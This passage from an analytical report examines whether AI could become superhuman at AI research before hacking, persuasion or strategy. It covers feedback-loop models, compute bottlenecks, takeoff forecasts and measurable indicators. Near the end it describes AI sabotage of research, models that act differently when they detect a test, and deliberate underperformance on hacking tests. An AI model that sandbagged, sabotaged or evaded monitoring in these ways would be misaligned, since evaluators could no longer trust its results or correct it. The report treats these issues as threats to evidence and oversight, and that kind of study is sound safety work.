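| 0 | 6 months | 6 months | 60 months |
| −0.2 | 6.9 months | 20.9 months | 121 months |

In the first row, the doublings get so short that infinitely many would fit into less than four years. That can't happen, so some factor the formula leaves out would have to stop the acceleration.

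The assumption that L grows in proportion to S is also too simple for today's AI. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes two effects of better technology: more AI labour from each chip, and a smaller share of research tasks that only people can do. The tasks left to people limit how much the extra labour helps, as they do in coding.

### How strong is the loop?

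Nobody has measured λ and β well for AI, but researchers can estimate their ratio from past growth rates. If software has improved at a steady rate while research effort has grown, the extra effort must have exactly offset the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. The ratio λ/β is then the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research effort. Progress accelerates if this ratio is above 1.

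*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) assumes that software efficiency and research effort had been tripling every year. That puts the ratio of their exponential growth rates at exactly 1, on the border between software progress speeding up and slowing down. But the estimates of software progress it cites range from 1.5 times a year, for small models, to 10 times. If research effort triples each year, these estimates put the ratio between 0.4 and 2.1.

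Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, thought the loop was likely to be stronger. Its 2025 paper *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* concluded that software was probably improving faster than research effort was growing. The paper measured effort by the number of human researchers, which is getting less accurate as AI does more of the work. If effort is growing much faster than the number of researchers, the ratio of software improvement to effort growth is lower than the paper estimated.

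Cunningham and colleagues also tried to check whether better software speeds up research enough for the loop to sustain its own acceleration. They estimate that doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to AI's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is enough if each point makes research at least 15% more productive. At that rate, doubling software efficiency would roughly double research productivity, as the simple model assumes.

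The real gain seems to have been smaller. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. If AI made Anthropic's staff four times as productive over that period, as they reported, each point raised their productivity by about 9%. Doubling software would then make research only about 48% more productive. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high, which would make the feedback loop even weaker. But they also think the gain per point has been rising, so an average since early 2025 may understate the current gain.

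METR's later finding that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast doesn't settle this. Burtsev (2026) points out in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* that extra chips or staff can make progress fast even if each improvement contributes less and less to the next. A loop strong enough to accelerate by itself may also look like ordinary progress at first. The loop might not exist within any one company if several companies improve quickly by learning from one another's discoveries.

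### Would scarce compute stop the acceleration?

The simple formula leaves out the chips that experiments need. To show how much a shortage of them matters, economists use a formula in which compute and labour both start at 1:

speed of progress = (½ × compute^ρ + ½ × labour^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The number ρ measures how easily labour can replace compute. If ρ is negative and compute stays fixed, progress can never exceed 2^(−1/ρ) times its original speed, however much labour is added.

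| ρ | Speed with 1,000 times the labour and the same chips | Limit with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 times | 2 times |
| −0.4 | 5 times | 6 times |
| −0.2 | 10 times | 32 times |
| −0.1 | 18 times | 1,024 times |
| 0 | 32 times | No limit |

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, writing for Epoch AI, expected a shortage of compute to stop the loop early. They had no good estimate for AI research, so they used one from American manufacturing that corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4. They concluded that software efficiency would rise less than tenfold before the acceleration ended. They also noted that, among the kinds of software they had studied, AI had the fastest progress and the fastest growth in compute for experiments, each around three- to fourfold a year. This suggests that experiments matter, but it doesn't show how far clever researchers could make up for a lack of them.

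Tom Davidson replied in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that factories are a poor guide to AI research. Estimates like the one from manufacturing often come from data in which the ratio of workers to equipment varied by only about a factor of two, whereas AI could multiply research labour by thousands. They also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making every worker smarter. And better software reduces the compute each experiment needs, so a company can run more experiments on the same chips.

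A sceptic could answer that the experiments that matter are nearly as large as a company's biggest models, and that better software doesn't let the company run more of them. Davidson replies that the world has been able to run fewer and fewer of these experiments over the past ten years, because the biggest training runs have grown faster than the total supply of AI chips. Yet progress didn't slow. Perhaps a growing number of researchers made up for the missing experiments, but that would also suggest that labour can replace experiments.

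Davidson's best guess was that ρ lies between −0.2 and 0, so compute would become a serious limit only late in the acceleration. He gave a 10 to 40% chance that AI software would improve at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. As chips got cheaper relative to wages, the companies used much more compute per employee, which suggests that compute and employees can easily replace each other. The estimated elasticity of substitution was 2.58, and any value above 1 makes a software-only intelligence explosion plausible.

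But the answer reversed when Whitfill and Wu replaced raw compute with the number of experiments close to the size of the biggest models. Each such experiment took more compute than before because the models had grown. The elasticity was now about zero, which means that extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments. In that case, progress could accelerate without more chips only if ideas got easier to find.

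We can't tell from the study which answer is right, because it had only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu also assumed, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024, that research always used a third as much compute as training. Epoch AI, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, estimates that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year went into experiments and only 10% into final training runs. A constant error in the share wouldn't bias the results, but a share that changed over time could, and Whitfill and Wu warn that such a change might make their second estimate badly wrong. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill say the whole debate relies on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise.

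The most serious compute problem may be that the best ideas work only in large models. Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports that the improvements that help most at scale also take the most compute to find and test. In a more recent article, Forethought accepts that software might improve only half as fast if companies stopped making training runs bigger. That would halve λ/β, so a ratio of 1.4, at which progress accelerates, would become 0.7, at which it slows. Forethought expects the loop to be strong, but still thinks this could very plausibly block a software-only explosion.

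A shortage of compute might delay the acceleration by years without preventing it, because better AI earns money that can buy more chips. In a simple simulation from *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), AI did all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, and growth became explosive within six years.

### Why research still takes time

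Even with plenty of chips, some steps have to happen one after another. If each of ten experiments takes a week and depends on the result of the one before, a million AI researchers still need ten weeks. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) argues that standard models ignore this limit. AI companies can raise the limit by finding better ways to divide up work, but if they can't raise it fast enough, automation might speed up progress without making it accelerate indefinitely.

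Copies of the same AI also tend to have the same blind spots. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

Companies also have to train a new model before they can benefit from most discoveries. Suppose every gain in research ability leads to another gain 1.5 times as large, but only when the next model is ready. However many AI researchers there are, an initial gain can then grow at most 3.4-fold in a year if a new model is ready every four months, or 11-fold if one is ready every two months. A legal waiting period like the one Amodei proposed would slow this growth by making each cycle longer.

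### How long might the takeoff last?

Forecasters call the period of rapid progress a takeoff. AI Futures Project measures it from the first automated coder to superintelligence. In December 2025, Lifland gave these chances:

| Length of takeoff | From the AI Futures Model | Lifland's overall view |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 26% | 30% |
| Under 3 years | 43% | 60% |

Lifland raised the three-year figure so much because the model leaves out AI's effect on chip design, manufacturing and the wider economy. In the model's median case, improvements in research taste alone can't sustain an acceleration, because each doubling of the speed-up in research would take 20% longer than the last. But in 38% of simulations, the doublings got faster.

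In August 2026 the group changed the model to allow for the time it takes to train a new AI with each set of software improvements. This made very fast takeoffs less likely. At the same time, Lifland slightly raised his estimate of how quickly AI's research taste would improve, which makes them more likely. Another forecaster in the group gave a 25% chance that, because of unforeseen delays, it would take at least six months to get from an automated coder to an AI that matches top experts at virtually everything.

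A takeoff in this sense begins before AI is superhuman at research, so AI's research skill would be ahead of its other skills for less time than the whole takeoff lasts. On Lifland's December figures, its lead over other cognitive skills has at least a 60% chance of lasting less than three years. Robots could take longer, because the group's definition of superintelligence covers only cognitive tasks.

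### From AI research to everything else

Suppose that AI would take 24 months to become superhuman at some skill at today's pace of research. Developers would spend 6 of those months gathering real-world data, which they can't hurry, and 18 on research. If AI research becomes ten times as fast, the wait is:

6 + (18 ÷ 10) = 7.8 months

So the wait falls by about two thirds rather than nine tenths, because gathering the data still takes six months. Making research a hundred times as fast would shorten the wait by only about another month and a half.

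Better AI might also need less data. If a new learning method needs a tenth as much, and gathering it takes a tenth as long, the wait falls to 0.6 + 1.8 = 2.4 months. Forethought concedes that AI might at first improve much more slowly at other work than at AI research. But it expects a superintelligent AI researcher to invent ways to learn from as few examples as people do, which would let developers gather the data for most jobs in a few months.

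Its best argument is that learning methods carry over to new tasks much better than trained models do. A model trained on chess plays Go badly, but the same training method has produced models that mastered each game. A method that AI discovers inside a data centre might therefore also work for training AI to handle sales calls or factory jobs.

Forethought acknowledges that the first AI systems to do AI research will probably learn less efficiently than people. They will be good at today's methods partly because people have written millions of articles and programs about them. When AI invents a new method, nobody will have written about it, so the next model may understand it less well. Forethought thinks this would slow progress but not stop it from accelerating.

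Cunningham and colleagues are less confident that progress would spread. They think AI might become excellent at raising benchmark scores but remain worse at major breakthroughs, such as methods that let AI learn efficiently in new surroundings. Forethought's argument relies on those breakthroughs. Without them, progress might be much faster in software, games and mathematics than in messier fields. But Cunningham and colleagues accept that an AI trying to raise a benchmark score might happen to find a better way to learn, and that narrow progress could then quickly become broad.

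The next table applies the same calculation to four capabilities. The starting figures are invented, but they differ according to how much each capability depends on slow events outside a data centre.

| Capability | Wait at today's pace | Part that nobody can hurry | Wait with research 10 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | 18 months | 2 months | 4 months |
| Strategy | 36 months | 12 months | 14 months |
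| Biology | 48 months | 24 months | 26 months |
| Robotics | 60 months | 30 months | 33 months |

**Persuasion** would probably follow soonest, if it hadn't already come first, because short conversations give quick feedback. It would take longer to find out whether people's minds stay changed, or whether an AI can win somebody's trust over a year and then abuse it. But an AI wouldn't need to know either of these things to get someone to sign a document the next day.

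**Strategy** is harder to estimate. If strategic judgement comes mostly from experience with real opponents, AI could need years of wars and negotiations to learn it, and the 12 months in the table may be far too short. But human strategists see few wars and learn much of what they know from history and argument. If a better learning method lets AI do the same, strategic skill could follow almost as soon as persuasion.

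In **biology**, products would lag behind designs, because cells and animals take time to grow and observing a drug's two-year effects takes two years. Better simulations could replace some experiments once biologists had checked them against real results. A weapon might need less testing than a medicine, since it wouldn't have to be safe.

**Robotics** would have to wait for better control software and for factories to build the robots. The software could come quickly, since a thousand robots practising at once can gather three years of experience in about a day. But if robots stayed scarce, a company could have an AI that could explain exactly how to repair a power station and no robots to do the work.

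## What evidence would confirm or refute an AI-research-first path?

The clearest confirmation would be an AI that matched the best humans at AI research while the best hackers, negotiators and strategists were still better than any AI. Progress at AI research alone wouldn't confirm this path, because AI could be improving just as fast at hacking. Most measurements researchers have proposed cover only AI research, so they could show that superhuman AI research is close but not that it is coming first.

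### What makes an indicator useful?

An observation favours one hypothesis over another if it is more likely when the first is true than when the second is. The likelihood ratio is the observation's probability under the first hypothesis divided by its probability under the second. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds between the hypotheses unchanged, and a ratio of 10 multiplies the odds in favour of the first by ten.

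Suppose somebody thinks four orders are equally likely, so each starts at 25%. The table uses invented probabilities to show how two possible observations in the next year would change those estimates. In the first, AI's time horizon doubles twice more. In the second, AI gets better than the best researchers at choosing experiments but still loses to the best persuaders and strategists.

| What comes first | Chance of longer time horizons | Belief after seeing them | Chance of research taste pulling ahead | Belief after seeing it |
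|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI research | 90% | 26% | 40% | 60% |
| Hacking | 90% | 26% | 20% | 30% |
| Persuasion | 85% | 24% | 2% | 3% |
| All roughly together | 85% | 24% | 5% | 7% |

Because the starting beliefs are equal, each new belief is that row's chance divided by the column's total. For example, 40 ÷ (40 + 20 + 2 + 5) is about 60%.

Longer time horizons barely change the odds of which capability comes first, since we expect them in every case. AI pulling ahead in research taste would be 20 times as likely if AI research came first as if persuasion did, but only twice as likely as if hacking did, because AI might already have overtaken the best hackers. Only a test of hacking could distinguish AI research coming first from hacking coming first.

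If the year passed without research taste pulling ahead, confidence in an AI-research-first path would fall only from 25% to 18%, because research taste was not very likely to pull ahead that soon.

It's also easy to count the same evidence twice. If Anthropic's staff overestimate how much AI helps them, their answers to a survey and a Slack poll will probably both be too high, so the poll adds little to the survey.

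### What should we expect to see by 2029?

The four hypotheses are about when AI passes the best humans at a whole skill, not a narrow version of it. "Roughly together" means that AI passes the best humans at research, hacking, persuasion and strategy within about six months of each other.

If AI becomes superhuman at AI research first, strong signs of it could appear in 2027. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all now expect a superhuman AI researcher that year unless developers deliberately slow down. Before METR's assessment of Anthropic, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave only a 50% chance of one before 2029. They calculate that the amount by which AI is speeding up progress is five months ahead of AI 2027's prediction. Mowshowitz cites an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027.

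On this path, experts should start accepting AI agents' papers in 2027, and companies should soon let AI decide which ideas get a large training run. The best human hackers would still outperform AI against alert defenders, and the best human negotiators would still get better deals than AI, until AI overtook them in 2028 or 2029. If 2027 ends without a superhuman AI researcher, Lifland and colleagues will have been wrong about the date, but AI research could still come first if AI also gains the other skills later than they predicted.

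If hacking comes first, AI should beat the best human teams at breaking into well-defended networks and staying hidden, perhaps as early as 2027. Investigators would find attacks that used methods no person had thought of. AI companies would still need people to choose research directions, possibly until 2029 or later.

If AI becomes superhuman at persuasion before AI research, it should outdo top negotiators in spoken discussions that last weeks, with people who know they are talking to an AI and can ask colleagues for advice. We should also see effects outside experiments, such as companies letting AI negotiate their largest contracts. At the same time, experts would still be rejecting AI's research papers.

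If the skills arrive together, agents should go from failing most complete jobs to finishing most of them within a few model releases, both in research and in other fields. They would meet Epoch's standard for its employees at about the same time as they started writing acceptable research papers, and they would catch up with the best human hackers and negotiators within the same few months.

If a superhuman AI researcher produced a superhuman hacker and a superhuman negotiator three months later, annual tests would show all three arriving at once, even though AI research came first.

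### Fourteen ways to measure automated research

In March 2026, Chan and colleagues proposed fourteen metrics for tracking AI R&D automation and its effects. Companies and outside researchers already collect some of them. In November, OpenAI published figures on how its researchers spend their time, what they think of AI, how much code they change, how many experiments they run, and how its use of agents compares with labour costs.

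| Metric | Who collects it? |
|---|---|
| AI's scores on AI research tasks | AI companies, METR and Epoch AI |
| Results of AI alone, people alone and mixed teams | METR has done related trials with software developers |
| How often a company's oversight catches an AI told to sabotage research | Researchers have run related tests, mostly in artificial settings |
| AI's tendency to cheat, deceive or sabotage in tests | AI companies and outside researchers |
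| The yearly fall in compute needed for a given score | Outside researchers make estimates |
| Staff's views on how much AI helps | Anthropic and OpenAI |
| AI's part in major decisions, such as starting a large training run | Only a proposal in March 2026 |
| How researchers spend their time | OpenAI |
| The share of AI's work that turns out to have defects | Only a proposal in March 2026 |
| AI's attempts to subvert real research | OpenAI was building monitoring in March, and companies have disclosed some incidents |
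| The number of researchers and the spread of their performance | Companies have staff records, and METR has seen Anthropic's headcount |
| How a company divides its compute between activities | Epoch AI has estimated this for OpenAI in 2024 |
| Compute's share of research spending | OpenAI publishes a related figure |
| What AI may do without a person's approval | Only a proposal in March 2026 |

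Several of these metrics are ambiguous on their own. Suppose a company spends $4 billion a year on researchers and $6 billion on compute, so compute's share is 60%. If it raises its compute spending to $16 billion, the share rises to 80%. AI agents may have taken over a lot of research, or the company may just be training a bigger model. Figures on how much compute goes to training models and how much to running them would help distinguish the two, because agents use compute to run models.

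Falling headcount is another possible sign of automation. But Chan and colleagues point out that people can become more valuable just before full automation, because AI makes them more productive but can't yet replace them. A company might therefore keep hiring researchers until shortly before it needs none, so continued hiring would be weak evidence that automation is far away.

Researchers' use of time is more informative. Chan and colleagues suggest software that uses AI to classify what is on a researcher's screen. If people spend less time designing experiments and more time checking AI's designs, AI is taking over work that requires taste. Researchers may not want their employer to watch their screens, and the software would miss any thinking they do away from their computers.

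Some of the most useful figures are also the most sensitive, so Chan and colleagues want governments to set up confidential reporting of AI's role in major decisions, its attempts at subversion, how compute is divided, and the share of spending that goes to compute. Governments could then publish totals for the whole industry.

None of the fourteen metrics measures persuasion or strategy. Chan and colleagues designed them to study the automation of AI research rather than to find out which skills AI gains first.

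### A list of tasks and a set of triggers

Epoch AI proposed its catalogue of AI research tasks in June 2026 because the standard American database of occupations is too vague. The closest occupation there includes the task "Analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", which could describe almost anything an AI engineer does. Epoch's catalogue has six categories and rates each task from 0 to 5, where 0 means AI adds nothing, 3 means it does large parts of the task under close direction, and 5 means it needs little or no human involvement.

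The catalogue could show whether AI is learning research taste or just more engineering. Epoch split work that involves taste into especially small tasks, such as deciding whether to scale up a particular training recipe. If the ratings for those tasks rose from 2 to 4 in a year, that would be better evidence that a superhuman AI researcher is coming than another rise in coding scores.

An average across the catalogue would be less useful. If AI did 59 of 60 tasks perfectly but couldn't tell which ideas were worth testing, the average would be close to 5 and companies would still need researchers. The ratings so far are Epoch's subjective judgements. Epoch also warns that future AI might improve AI by methods unlike anything people do, which a list of human tasks would not include.

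In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) recommend that governments decide in advance which developments would lead them to revise their plans. They suggest two examples: AI completing software projects of several weeks by itself, or AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. Both are signs that very capable AI may be close. The first is weak evidence about the order in which AI will gain skills, for the same reason that longer time horizons are. The second is stronger evidence, but companies could reach it by automating only coding, depending on how "half of AI research" is measured.

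Sarma and colleagues also think yearly assessments would be too slow if AI changes quickly in the late 2020s. They want analysts to track many indicators in real time, including time horizons, scores on private tests and researchers' own accounts of how much AI helps them. Real-time tracking would make it easier to notice a gap of only a few months between superhuman AI research and superhuman hacking.

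### Which results would count against AI-research-first?

These predictions are rough judgements about the next one to three years.

| Indicator | If AI research comes first | If hacking comes first | If persuasion comes first | If all come together | Reading in December 2026 | Result that would count against AI-research-first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon on software tasks | Grows | Grows | Grows | Grows | About a working week | A long stall, but only weakly |
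| Complete research projects | Experts accept AI's papers soon | Experts still reject them | Experts still reject them | Experts accept them as AI masters other skills | Graders rejected both papers | Experts still reject them after AI has passed the best hackers or persuaders |
| Choosing experiments | AI passes the best researchers early | AI stays behind | AI stays behind | AI passes them as it masters other skills | AI sometimes beats experts at choosing between two ideas | AI still lacks taste when it masters another dangerous skill |
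| Breaking into networks with alert defenders | Best humans stay ahead | AI wins | Best humans stay ahead | AI wins within the same few months | AI beat a hardened network with no active defenders | AI beats the best teams while people still direct AI research |
| Long negotiations | Best humans stay ahead | Best humans stay ahead | AI wins | AI wins within the same few months | AI beats champion debaters, but only in short text conversations | AI beats the best negotiators first |
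| Political and military exercises | Best humans stay ahead | Best humans stay ahead | Best humans probably stay ahead | AI wins within the same few months | No convincing test | AI beats the best strategists first |
| Office work | Research improves faster | No clear prediction | No clear prediction | Both reach a professional standard together | No model met Epoch's standard | Both reach that standard within a few months |
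| AI's effect on the speed of AI progress | Keeps growing | May level off | May level off | Keeps growing | Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast, mostly because of AI | It levels off while hacking or persuasion keeps improving |

The rows on research, hacking and negotiation are most useful together. Suppose experts accept seven out of ten papers by AI agents in mid-2028. If the best human hackers and negotiators still beat AI then, AI research probably came first. If AI had already beaten the best hackers in 2027, hacking came first.

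### What could spoil the evidence?

Secrecy hides AI research more than it hides hacking or persuasion, so the public could see superhuman hacking first even if AI became superhuman at AI research earlier. Silence from an AI company is about equally likely under all four hypotheses, so it barely helps us distinguish between them.

METR was at least allowed to say when Anthropic had redacted something and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. But METR thought much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, so publishing all of it might not settle the argument. Sarma and colleagues think competition and possible regulation make companies reluctant to share automation figures on their own. They suggest an industry-wide agreement, perhaps with the government's help.

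Tests can also become too easy at different times for different skills, which can make one skill seem to overtake another. If AI gets full marks on every hacking test in 2027 but can still improve on research tests, a chart would show hacking scores levelling off while research scores kept rising. Chan and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.6 had already maxed out all of Anthropic's hacking tests. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR warned in May that its estimates above 16 hours were unreliable, although it has since added longer tasks.

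Sarma and colleagues say that leading benchmarks often last less than two years, and they recommend some benchmarks that add new questions every month. Adding long tasks that often would be hard, since timing two experts on each of fifty 32-hour tasks takes 3,200 hours of skilled work.

The bias in staff surveys may change over time. Chan and colleagues suggest that people may overrate AI when it is new and underrate it once they expect more. They may also forget to count a task that AI took over so completely that they no longer think of it as their job. A survey could therefore show AI's help levelling off when that help was still growing.

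Companies' records of real work are a useful check on forecasts based on benchmarks. Naam argues that time horizons inside OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than those forecasts implied. If he is right, the forecasts overstate how soon AI will do research without people. AI's skill at real hacking may lag behind its test results in the same way, so this is better evidence about when AI will gain these capabilities than about which it will gain first.

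Companies also train their models for the skills that people measure. Epoch AI found that AI progress had accelerated mostly on measures of programming and mathematics, which companies had targeted and where programs can check the answers. Progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to check. Tests that companies can't train for, such as shadow evaluations that use unpublished papers, are better evidence.

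A model may also behave differently when it knows it is being tested. In a study described in METR's *Notes*, researchers used AI agents to explore 19 tests of alignment and 36 of ability. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because the setting looked fake. A model that behaves well only during alignment tests could make automated research look safer than it is. One that deliberately does badly on hacking tests could make it seem that AI research ability comes before hacking ability.

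The hardest problem is comparing such different skills. Epoch's index allows this for some of them. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra scored 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering, below Claude Fable 5.1's 167 in the latter. But these scores compare models with one another, not with the best human mathematicians or engineers.

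Time horizons compare AI with people, and METR has found similar exponential trends outside software. But they only make sense for tasks that a person can finish and somebody can score. A peace negotiation that takes two years isn't necessarily harder than one that takes two weeks, and either may fail however good the negotiators are.

Contests against the best humans, with the same rules and time limits for both sides, would be a fairer test. For strategy, experienced officers could play war games against AI while judges scored the results without knowing which side was which. If the AI's true win rate were 60%, the organisers would need about 200 games to show reliably that it was better than the officers. At two days a game, that would take 400 days of play, and AI companies would have released several new models by then.
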